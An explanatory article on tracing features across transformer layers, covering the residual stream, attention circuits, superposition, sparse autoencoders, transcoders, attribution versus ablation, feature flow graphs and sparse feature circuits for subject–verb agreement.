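# Tracing how features affect one another across the layers of a transformer

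## Features, layers and the residual stream

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a trained neural network carries out. Much of their work concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer turns text into lists of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers and predicts the next piece of text. Researchers can record every number along the way, but the numbers are unlabeled. Tracing features means breaking those numbers into parts that a person can name, such as "this word is a Polish surname", then establishing which parts in early layers caused which parts in later ones.

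Much of the vocabulary and algebra comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They rewrote the transformer's equations in an equivalent form that would be slow to run but is easier to analyze, and applied this form to models far smaller than any commercial one.

### The residual stream as a sum

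A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The layers then update the vector at each position in the text. A standard layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations for each step.

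For tracing, the important fact is how one part of the model hands its results to the next. No part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that at any depth the vector at a given position equals

embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far.

This running sum is the residual stream.

To compute the input to a unit in layer 20, the model multiplies the residual stream, entry by entry, by a fixed list of weights (the direction that the unit "reads") and adds up the results. This is a dot product, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. The unit's input is therefore the sum of a term from the embedding, a term from layer 1, a term from layer 2 and so on, and a researcher can calculate each term separately. What layer 1 added stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative, so layers 2 to 19 don't need to relay it.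 The same arithmetic applies at the output, where Ferrando and colleagues split each logit into contributions from individual heads and MLP layers.

Elhage and colleagues described this using virtual weights, the product of the weights with which one layer writes to the stream and the weights with which a later layer reads from it. This product acts as a direct connection between the two layers, however many layers lie between them. It is called "virtual" because the model's files don't contain it as a separate matrix. Between two single units, the virtual weight is one number, the dot product of the direction the earlier unit writes and the direction the later unit reads. If the directions are perpendicular, the number is zero and the later unit receives nothing directly from the earlier one.

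Far more neurons write to the residual stream than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space in the stream. The neurons write roughly the opposite of the direction they read, which would erase it. Such a deletion may explain why an early layer's signal is missing from a late layer.

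### What attention heads move, and from where

An attention head does two jobs, and the 2021 framework separates them. For each position, the head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. These weights, the attention pattern, add up to one. The head then takes the vectors at those positions, transforms them with a fixed matrix and adds the weighted mixture to the stream at the current position. In symbols, with *a*(*i*, *j*) for the attention that position *i* pays to position *j* and *x*(*j*) for the stream there,

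output at *i* = sum over *j* of *a*(*i*, *j*) × OV × *x*(*j*).

The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") sets the head's attention pattern, using information from both the source and destination positions. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") uses information from only the source position to determine what the head copies and in which direction it writes the copy.

A small flaw in one-layer models shows that the division is real. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases the head attends to "keep", and its OV circuit promotes both "mind" and "bay" because it has no access to whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head therefore also raises the probability of the incorrect phrase "keep … in bay".

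The split also gives researchers a useful trick. They run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with the recorded patterns held fixed. With the patterns frozen, each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it copies, and contributions from different sources simply add up. In a model that has nothing but attention layers, the logits themselves become a linear function of the input tokens. (Like the framework itself, this sets aside normalisation, the rescaling of the stream before each layer reads it.)

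A frozen attention pattern doesn't explain why the head attended where it did, and this can hide the most important step. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. In a two-layer model, a first-layer head adds information to the position of "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a second-layer head uses this information to find "Sally" and copies it as the prediction. Elhage and colleagues named such second-layer heads induction heads. The first head affects the prediction through the second head's QK circuit, so someone who traced only the copied content would reach "Sally" but miss the first head. Even for models this small, the first published chart of connections between heads was slightly wrong because of a software bug. The corrected chart showed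 that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

More importantly, the 2021 analysis left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. A neuron in an MLP takes a dot product with the stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function and writes its own direction to the stream in proportion to the output. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. If one earlier layer supplies 2 and another supplies −3, the neuron's output is zero, although the 2 alone would have produced an output of 2. There is no general way to divide a neuron's output among its inputs, so Elhage and colleagues could not carry their linear expansion through these layers as they had through attention.

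### Superposition and sparse features

To trace effects across a transformer's layers, researchers must choose which units to follow. Many neurons are poor units because they have no single meaning. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

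The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks so small that the right answer was known in advance. In one of them, five features had to fit into two dimensions, where only two directions can be perpendicular. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually absent, the network stored more of them along overlapping directions.

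Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another. If five directions stand at equal angles in a plane, a feature that is active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours. A nonlinear function with a suitable threshold can filter out small amounts of interference, and sparse features are seldom active together, so the network gains more from overlap than it loses. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. That large models also represent features this way is a widely held hypothesis, and superposition is probably not the only reason for mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training would favour a mixed neuron although nothing is in superposition. The example has a single neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. The best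 achievable prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires on one of the inputs and about 0.7 if it fires on two.

If features are directions that overlap and seldom fire, then a suitable algorithm might recover them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations at one point from a few active features. Its encoder computes the activation of each feature *i* from the model's activation vector *x*:

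*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · (*x* − *b*) + *c*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the direction that the feature reads, *d*ᵢ is the direction that it writes, and *b* and *c*ᵢ are learned constants. The decoder rebuilds *x* as *b* plus the sum of all *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. Training penalises the squared difference between *x* and this copy. It also penalises the sum of the activations, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples from an MLP layer with 512 neurons, and focused mostly on a dictionary (a set of learned features) with 4,096 entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) also starts by treating features as an oversized set of directions.

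"Feature" has never had a settled definition. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) considered three candidates without settling on one. People who trace computations mostly use a practical definition, in which a feature is a sparsely active unit in a trained dictionary, with one direction that it reads and one or more that it writes. This definition leaves open whether such a unit corresponds to something the model itself uses.

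### From lists of features to causes

An SAE lists the features that are active at some layer for some token, which might be features for surnames, for Polish words and for the start of a sentence. This list shows what the layer represents, but it does not show what produced those features or what the model will do with them. Sawant and Krejčí make a similar point about probes, which are simple classifiers that detect whether a layer contains some piece of information. They say that finding the information does not explain how the model uses it to produce an output.

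Two SAEs, one before an MLP layer and one after it, aren't enough to show how the earlier features affect the later ones in general. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain why in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. An SAE feature tends to combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so one feature affects the next through all of those neurons. A researcher can still measure the connection on a particular prompt, for instance by switching the earlier feature off, but the strength of the connection changes with the input. Someone who finds that a feature for Polish surnames activates a certain later feature still doesn't know whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether on some prompts the Polish feature fires and the later one doesn't.

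A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it takes the input to an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. As with an SAE, a training penalty keeps most of its features at zero. The trained transcoder can then replace the MLP layer, though it has many more units. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. In a cross-layer transcoder, features write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones.

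With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the only nonlinearity that belongs to a feature is its own activation function. Between a feature in layer 3 and a feature in layer 7 at the same position, there is a route that consists of nothing but addition. What the earlier feature contributes along that route is

activation of the earlier feature × (direction it writes · direction the later feature reads).

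The bracket is the virtual weight. It is the same for every prompt, and anyone with the trained transcoders can calculate it without running the model. Only the activation depends on the text. If the two features sit at different positions, an attention head has to carry the signal between them, and the contribution passes through the head's OV matrix and scales with its attention weight.

Dunefsky and colleagues used the prompt-independent half by itself to interpret a first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, without looking at any sentences. They took the dot product of the direction the feature reads and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores went to fragments such as "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames. However, some large virtual weights are less meaningful by-products of crowding.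 Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

Transcoder features seem to be about as readable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features of each kind, all from the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The sample is small and comes from one layer, so it doesn't support a much stronger claim.

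In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features whose reading and writing directions both line up with a single neuron of the original MLP. These features account for more than half of all feature activations in late layers. The remaining features vary more from one training run to the next, which makes it harder to regard them as parts of the model that the transcoder has uncovered, though they include interpretable concepts that single neurons lack.

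### Direct effects, indirect effects and ablation

A feature's direct effect on a later feature is the contribution that doesn't pass through any other feature. An indirect effect passes through at least one other feature, as when A drives D and D drives C. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build the maps in *Circuit Tracing* from direct effects. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model applies to the stream, so the input to any feature is exactly the sum of the direct effects that reach it. The feature switches on if that sum exceeds its threshold. They use "attribution" to mean dividing the sum into these direct effects.

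A small example with a two-dimensional residual stream shows what attribution captures and what it misses. Feature A has activation 3 and writes the direction (1, 0). Feature B has activation 2 and writes (0, 1). A later feature, C, reads (0.5, 0.5). Its activation equals its input above a threshold of 2 and is zero below it.

The virtual weight from A to C is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, and from B to C it is also 0.5. A's direct effect is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and B's is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. C receives 2.5 in total, which is above the threshold, so it is active at 2.5. Attribution assigns 60% of C's input to A and 40% to B. The two connections are equally strong, so the split is uneven only because A is more active than B on this prompt.

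In an ablation, a researcher deletes a component or sets its activation to zero and observes what changes. Ablating A alone reduces C's input to 1.0, which switches C off. Ablating B alone reduces the input to 1.5, which is also too little to activate C. Each ablation eliminates C's entire activation of 2.5. The two losses add up to 5.0, twice C's original activation, so they cannot be shares of it. C behaves like a test for whether A and B are both present, which the 60/40 split does not show.

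The difference between the two measures depends on the threshold. The table gives C's activation for the original threshold and for two lower ones.

| | Input to C | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1.2 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A removed | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B removed | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Attribution assigns 60% to A and 40% to B in every column. With a threshold of 1.2, removing A turns C off, but removing B does not. With a threshold of 0.5, removing A lowers C by 1.5 and removing B lowers it by 1.0, so ablation agrees exactly with attribution. The two methods agree as long as neither removal pushes C below its threshold.

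Ablation also includes indirect effects. Suppose A switches on another feature, D, in a layer between A and C, and D adds 0.5 to C's input. A's direct effect on C is still 1.5, but removing A now lowers C's input by 2.0 because D turns off too. The two measures therefore need separate experiments. The Python package *circuit-tracer* has one function that computes direct effects and another that sets features to chosen values and records how the output changes.

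Both measurements are harder in real models than in the example. An MLP's response to two inputs together is not the sum of its responses to each, and a transcoder only moves that problem into the thresholds of its features. Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before each layer reads it, so the strength of every contribution depends on all the others. Attention patterns also depend on earlier features, and a map with frozen patterns omits those influences. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. If a signal can pass through or bypass each of 50 layers, it has about a million billion possible routes. Learned features reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, and the part they miss still affects later layers but isn't attributed to any feature. When a researcher ablates a component, later layers, including their attention heads, sometimes compensate,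 so a feature that supplied most of the input can appear to have had no effect.

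## Following one feature through the layers by comparing directions

The simplest way to trace a feature is to start at one layer, find the feature with the most similar direction in the previous layer's dictionary, and repeat the search from there. This requires only the weights of the SAEs, with no text, attribution or ablation.

Since layers only add to the residual stream, a direction present after layer 10 should usually still be present after layer 11, and an SAE for layer 11 should learn a feature for it too. But researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and the features are in arbitrary order. Feature 500 at layer 10 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 11, so researchers have to work out which features correspond.

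### Matching a feature to its predecessors

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) traced features through Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. They used public SAEs with about 16,000 features each for the residual stream and the MLP outputs. They trained their own SAEs for the attention outputs because the public ones work on vectors of a different size.

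They represent each feature by its decoder vector, the direction that it writes, and compare two features by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a target feature with direction *f* in the stream after some layer, they compute

*s*(P) = the largest value of *f* · *d*ₖ over all features *k* at place P,

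where *d*ₖ is the decoder vector of feature *k* and P stands for three places in turn: the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. The stream after the layer is the sum of these three vectors, so anything in it must have come from at least one of them. The scores then suggest where the target came from.

| Similarity to the previous stream | Similarity to the attention or MLP output | Likely origin of the feature |
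|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by the layer |
| Low | High | Newly written by the layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

The cutoffs for "high" and "low" differ from layer to layer. Feature meanings change a lot over the depth of the model, so Laptev and colleagues match each layer only to the one before it and chain the matches together. The result is a flow graph, a path of residual-stream features with MLP and attention features joining it along the way.

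*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced an earlier method, SAE Match, which pairs features one to one. Given two dictionaries of the same size, it searches for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between decoder vectors. The paper reported that most features in the residual stream change little from one layer to the next. A one-to-one pairing matches every feature, even one that the layer has just created. Laptev and colleagues dropped the one-to-one constraint, so several features can share a match. They compared the two approaches by assigning the activations of layer 14's features to their matches in layer 15 and reconstructing the layer 15 residual stream from them. Plain cosine matching explained more of the variance than the one-to-one pairing did.

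### A particle physics feature from layer 0 to layer 24

Feature 14548 in the stream after layer 24 responds to particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model, according to its label on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Laptev and colleagues followed it back to the start of the model.

The chain begins at layer 0 with a feature for neglect or care in family relationships, which has no obvious connection to physics. The features at layers 1 to 3 have labels about scientific terminology and survey data. Particle physics appears at layer 4, and the match at layer 6 is about experiments to detect dark matter.

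The feature changes sharply at layer 7, where its similarity is only 0.30 to the dark matter feature before it but 0.82 to an MLP feature for datasets and classification. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the MLP added a theme of measurement to the physics already there, and the labels for the next several layers do mostly concern measurements in particle physics. In most of these layers, similarity is high to the previous stream and low to the MLP output, which is consistent with the layers carrying the feature over. The feature changes sharply again at layer 17, where its similarity is 0.48 to the previous stream and 0.79 to an MLP feature for gauge theories, the family of theories that includes the Standard Model. After this the labels shift from measurement towards theory.

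Laptev and colleagues class the features at layers 7 and 17 as processed, meaning that the layer modified an existing feature. The scores at layer 7 would fit "newly written" at least as well. In one of their steering experiments, they cut the graph wherever similarity to the previous stream fell below 0.5, which would break this chain at both layers. The cutoff therefore determines whether this counts as one feature evolving through 25 layers or three features in a row.

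### Removing the matches

Cosine similarity compares weights, so Laptev and colleagues checked whether matched features are also active together. They took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and picked five tokens from each sample. For every active feature, they recorded which of its three matches were also active.

The largest group consisted of features with no active match, which they labelled "From nowhere" and attributed to sporadic activations or matching errors. The shares of the other groups were unstable up to about layer 5. After layer 18, the share of features with only an MLP match declined, while the share with only a match in the previous stream grew. This suggests that late layers create fewer new features. A feature's origin can also change with the text. Features with only an attention match on one token had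 a 45% chance of appearing elsewhere with matches in both the attention output and the previous stream.

Attention matches were rare in Gemma but common in public SAEs for a Llama model. Laptev and colleagues suspect that their own attention SAEs were poorly trained, so the Gemma results probably understate how many features come from attention.

The more direct test was to delete a match and see whether the target feature switched off. The test covered 35 web texts, with five tokens per text and up to 25 features per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18, for a total of 13,106 active features. Deleting a match meant subtracting its direction, multiplied by its activation, from the previous stream, the attention output or the MLP output. Deleting the most similar feature switched off the target far more often than deleting a random choice from the five most similar. Ranking by cosine similarity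 therefore gives information about causal effects, even among features that all point in roughly the same direction.

However, many target features stayed active. When a feature had several active matches, Laptev and colleagues usually had to delete all of them to switch it off. In many cases, a feature with no active match left was about as likely to stay on as to switch off, so something other than the matches was sustaining it. They mention interactions between tokens in attention, and other features or layers, as possible causes. A few odd results suggest noise in the method. Some features gained an active attention match after their MLP match was deleted, even though attention runs before the MLP within a layer and the deletion could not have affected it.

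These deletions tested single steps. The evidence for longer chains comes from steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken features to change what a model writes. Laptev and colleagues started with ten physics features from layers 3 to 24, used flow graphs to find related features, and tried to stop the model from writing about physics. The prompt was "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated the continuations from 0 to 5 for coherence and for how closely they kept to the theme. Weakening the larger set of features across many layers worked better than weakening the ten starting features, and it was less sensitive to the chosen strength. But it also changed more directions in more places, which could account for part of the gain whether or not the graphs correctly show which features come from earlier ones.

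Steering across many layers to introduce themes such as weddings or religion usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. In a smaller experiment on research methods, steering worked best at layer 5, although all ten starting features came from layers 12 to 25. The settings had not been tuned carefully, and this result is provisional.

The graphs may also explain some side effects of steering. Other researchers had found that strongly boosting a layer 12 feature for London made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. The flow graph for this feature has fashion-related labels in the first half of the model. Laptev and colleagues knew about the side effect when they built the graph, which makes this weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

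### One dictionary for every layer

Another way to avoid mismatched dictionaries is to train only one. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream after every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Feature 500 is then the same feature at every layer, so a researcher can plot its activation from the first layer to the last. The experiments mainly used Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. On these models, the shared SAE left 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained, which is comparable to separate SAEs.

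Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream preserves information. To test this, they treated a feature's activation strengths as a distribution over layers and measured the variance of that distribution. The variance is zero if the feature is active at only one layer, and it increases as the activity spreads out across layers.

They calculated this variance for each token separately and for all tokens pooled, which can give different results. Suppose a feature fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, equally strongly. The variance is 0 for each token but 9 for the two pooled. If the feature instead fired at constant strength from layer 3 to layer 9 on both tokens, both calculations would give 4.

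Real features were much more like the feature that fires at layer 3 or layer 9. Pooled over 10 million tokens, the variance in layer for a typical feature was 54 to 88% of the variance for all features combined, so most features can appear at many depths. But the variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10% of the feature's pooled variance. A feature therefore tends to be active at a single layer on any one token, and that layer changes from token to token.

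This can be consistent with the finding that features change little between neighbouring layers, because small changes can add up. If a feature's direction has a similarity of 0.9 between neighbouring layers, and the turns are unrelated to one another, the similarity after ten layers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A flow graph would follow this drift step by step, while a shared dictionary would need several features to cover it. The SAE may also contribute, because it allows only 32 active features per vector. A feature can drop out because others are stronger, even if its direction is still in the stream. The stream's vectors also grow longer with depth, and Lawson and colleagues rescale them before encoding, so a contribution of constant size shrinks relative to the rest.

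They also checked whether the SAE had learned a separate copy of each feature for each layer. Such copies would point in similar directions, but few pairs of features did.

The pooled spread was generally greater in larger models, where the residual stream also changes less between neighbouring layers. This trend depends partly on the measure. The entropy of the distributions rose slightly with model size, but the number of layers at which each feature fires regularly showed no clear trend.

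Layers may use different coordinates for the same information, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason features appear to switch off. Lawson and colleagues tested this explanation with the tuned lens, which uses learned transformations to translate each layer's stream into the final layer's coordinates. They expected features to spread over more layers after this translation, but the pooled share fell to between 37 and 41%. The single-token share rose, but it is measured relative to the pooled variance, so part of the rise may only reflect the smaller denominator.

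Lawson and colleagues first tried encoding the vectors from all layers together as one long vector, but gave this up. It assigns each feature one activation for the whole model, so one can't plot how the activation changes from layer to layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic used this kind of joint encoding in their sparse crosscoders, where each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer. Crosscoders are designed to represent a feature that persists across layers as a single unit, so no one has to match it between layers afterwards.

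### Similar directions and causal connections

Matching compares only the directions that features write, but a feature's activation depends on the direction it reads, and in an SAE the two can differ. Suppose an earlier feature writes (1, 0), and a later one writes (0.96, 0.28) but reads (0, 1). Their decoder vectors have a similarity of 0.96, which is an excellent match, but the virtual weight between them is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the earlier feature contributes nothing to the later one. Training can favor such a reading direction when the SAE's dictionary contains another feature for (1, 0), because it helps distinguish the two features.

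Weak matches are also hard to interpret. The similarity of 0.30 at layer 7 is well above the 0.02 or so that is typical of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, but features aren't random directions. In the shared dictionary that Lawson and colleagues trained on the same model, the similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averaged 0.25. That dictionary was nine times larger, which makes close neighbours more likely, but the comparison suggests that 0.30 is weak evidence of descent.

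A direction that persists through the stream may still have little effect on later layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how strongly the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to different directions. At each layer, they computed a direction for every token in the vocabulary, based on how changes in the stream affect the model's chance of producing that token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They then passed each direction alone through the next layer's MLP and measured the length of the output vector. In the middle layers, these token directions produced outputs roughly ten times as long as random directions did. Directions written by single MLP neurons produced outputs about as long as those from random directions.

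They also found attention heads that copy these token directions between positions. They recorded the 25 highest-ranked tokens at each position, then switched off the top 1% of these heads. At the most affected layers, 67% of the tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after switching off random heads. So some directions affect later computation much more than others, which comparing decoder vectors cannot reveal. The MLP measurement covers only the next layer and leaves out everything else in the stream, so it does not by itself show that many later layers read the same direction.

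Matching can also miss causes. A new feature may combine several old ones. If a layer writes the equal sum of ten perpendicular features, the result has a similarity of only 0.32 to each, and the flow graph keeps at most one of them. An MLP can also respond to one direction by writing a completely different one. For example, a feature for a question about the past might cause a later layer to write a feature for verbs ending in "-ed". If the two directions were perpendicular, a flow graph would not connect them, even if removing the first feature always switched off the second.

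## Subject–verb agreement traced with gradients

Comparing directions misses some causal links between features, and finding them requires measuring how features affect one another. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) was an early attempt to do this for SAE features across a whole model. It estimates how much each feature affects the model's output and how much of that effect passes through each later feature.

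### The task and the prompt pairs

Their test case was subject–verb agreement in four sentence structures. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the next verb should be "have" rather than "has", and the model has to get this from "secretaries", several words back.

| Structure | Prompt | The other prompt in the pair | Verbs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
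| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

The prompts in a pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so any difference in the model's output must come from that.

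They studied Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Gemma 2 2B. For Pythia they trained SAEs on the embeddings and on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input has dimensions. For Gemma they used public SAEs with 16,384 features each on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but not on the embeddings.

### Estimating the effect of a feature

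Let *m* be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The model reads "The teacher", which Marks and colleagues call the clean prompt. To measure the effect of a feature, one changes its activation to the value it has on the other prompt, "The teachers" (the patch prompt), lets the rest of the model run, and records the change in *m*:

effect = *m*(clean prompt, with the feature set to its patch value) − *m*(clean prompt).

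This is activation patching. Marks and colleagues call the result an indirect effect, a term from causal statistics, but it includes every path from the feature to the output, so it is closer to an ablation than to a direct effect.

The exact measurement needs a separate run for every feature at every token. Going by the averages that Marks and colleagues report for their Pythia SAEs, about 1,900 features are active on a typical token, so one short sentence would take thousands of runs.

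Attribution patching avoids this with calculus. The gradient of *m* with respect to a feature's activation *a* is the rate at which *m* changes when *a* changes slightly. For a small change Δ,

*m*(*a* + Δ) ≈ *m*(*a*) + Δ × gradient.

Subtracting *m*(*a*) from both sides gives the estimate:

effect ≈ (patch activation − clean activation) × gradient at the clean activation.

Suppose a feature for singular nouns has activation 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient is −0.4. The estimated effect is (0 − 3) × (−0.4) = 1.2, a shift towards "are". Two forward passes provide all the activations and one backward pass provides all the gradients, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every feature in the model. When there is no second prompt, Marks and colleagues use zero as the patch activation.

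A feature with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. The method finds what differs between the two prompts, so it may miss parts of the computation that they share.

### When one gradient misleads

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the clean activation to the patch activation. Suppose instead that *m* rises with the feature's activation up to 1 and then stays flat:

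*m*(*a*) = min(*a*, 1).

The feature has activation 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the patch prompt. Setting it to 0 lowers *m* from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the curve is flat at 4, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero. With the prompts swapped, the gradient at 0 is 1 and the estimate is 4, four times the true effect of 1.

Integrated gradients, a method that researchers first developed to explain predictions in terms of their inputs, averages the gradient over points between the two activations:

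effect ≈ (patch activation − clean activation) × average gradient along the path.

Marks and colleagues use ten evenly spaced points, starting at the patch value and stopping just short of the clean one. In the example, these are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.3 and the estimated effect is −4 × 0.3 = −1.2. With more points, the average approaches 0.25 and the estimate approaches −1.

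The extra accuracy requires more computation. Moving one feature partway changes the features that depend on it, so features in successive layers can't share a pass. The added computation grows with the number of points and the depth of the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a variant that needs less computation. It takes the gradient at a random point on the path and gives the same average in expectation.

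Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 prompts. Attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there, so the researchers used that method for their circuits. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) had found the opposite error for connections between larger model components, where attribution patching's estimates were about twice the true effects and correlated only weakly with them (R² = 0.27). As in the toy example, a single gradient can be too large or too small depending on where along the curve it is taken.

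### Edges and error nodes

An edge runs from an earlier node *u* to a later node *d*. Its weight is the effect on *m* of patching *u*, counting only what reaches *d* directly and then continues from *d* to the output. The linear estimate has three factors:

edge weight ≈ (change in *u*) × (gradient of *d* with respect to *u*) × (gradient of *m* with respect to *d*).

The middle factor holds every node between *u* and *d* constant, which excludes effects that pass through other features. If *u* rises by 2, each unit of *u* adds 0.5 to *d*, and each unit of *d* adds 0.3 to *m*, then the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. Because of the last factor, a strong connection to a feature with no influence on the verb gets a weight near zero.

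In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues reported that their SAEs left 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained. Even small errors can affect the model's predictions. The SAE for the residual stream after Pythia's layer 3 explains 96% of the variance, but replacing the real vector with the SAE's reconstruction removes about 5% of what that vector contributes to the predictions, as measured by the loss.

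Marks and colleagues therefore kept the errors. At each place with an SAE, they rewrote the activation vector as

features × their directions + a constant + error.

This sum equals the original vector exactly, so the model computes the same output as before. The error becomes a node with its own effect and edges. It is a whole vector with no label, so nobody can interpret it, but the graph shows how much of the effect passes through it.

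When Marks and colleagues compute the gradients for the features at a given place in the model, they treat the error there as a constant. Otherwise, the software would recalculate the error as the original vector minus the reconstruction. Any increase in a feature would then reduce the error by the same amount, and every feature would have a gradient of zero.

The final step averages the scores over many pairs and discards nodes and edges whose average effect is below a chosen threshold, leaving the sparse feature circuit.

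### How much of the behaviour the circuits reproduce

To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value at that token position and ran the model on new sentences. They define faithfulness as

(*m* with only the circuit − *m* with everything averaged) ÷ (*m* with the full model − *m* with everything averaged).

A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the correct verb. Completeness is the same ratio for everything outside the circuit and should be near 0. They left the first third of each circuit out of the test because features in early layers respond to specific words, and the new sentences contained different words.

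| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that explain most of the behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |

Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' performance on the task. To get the same effect by removing neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

Part of the features' advantage comes from the error nodes, each of which can hold far more information than a single neuron. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream errors severely damaged the circuits and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage.

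Human raters also found the features easier to understand than neurons. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 100, they gave average scores of 33 to random neurons in Pythia, 53 to random features, and 62 to the features that most influenced agreement across a relative clause. The raters, who were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, often labelled features by topic and overlooked grammar, which matters most for this task.

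### The mechanism for agreement

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get circuits small enough to label by hand. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21. By this measure, the mechanism the researchers describe accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

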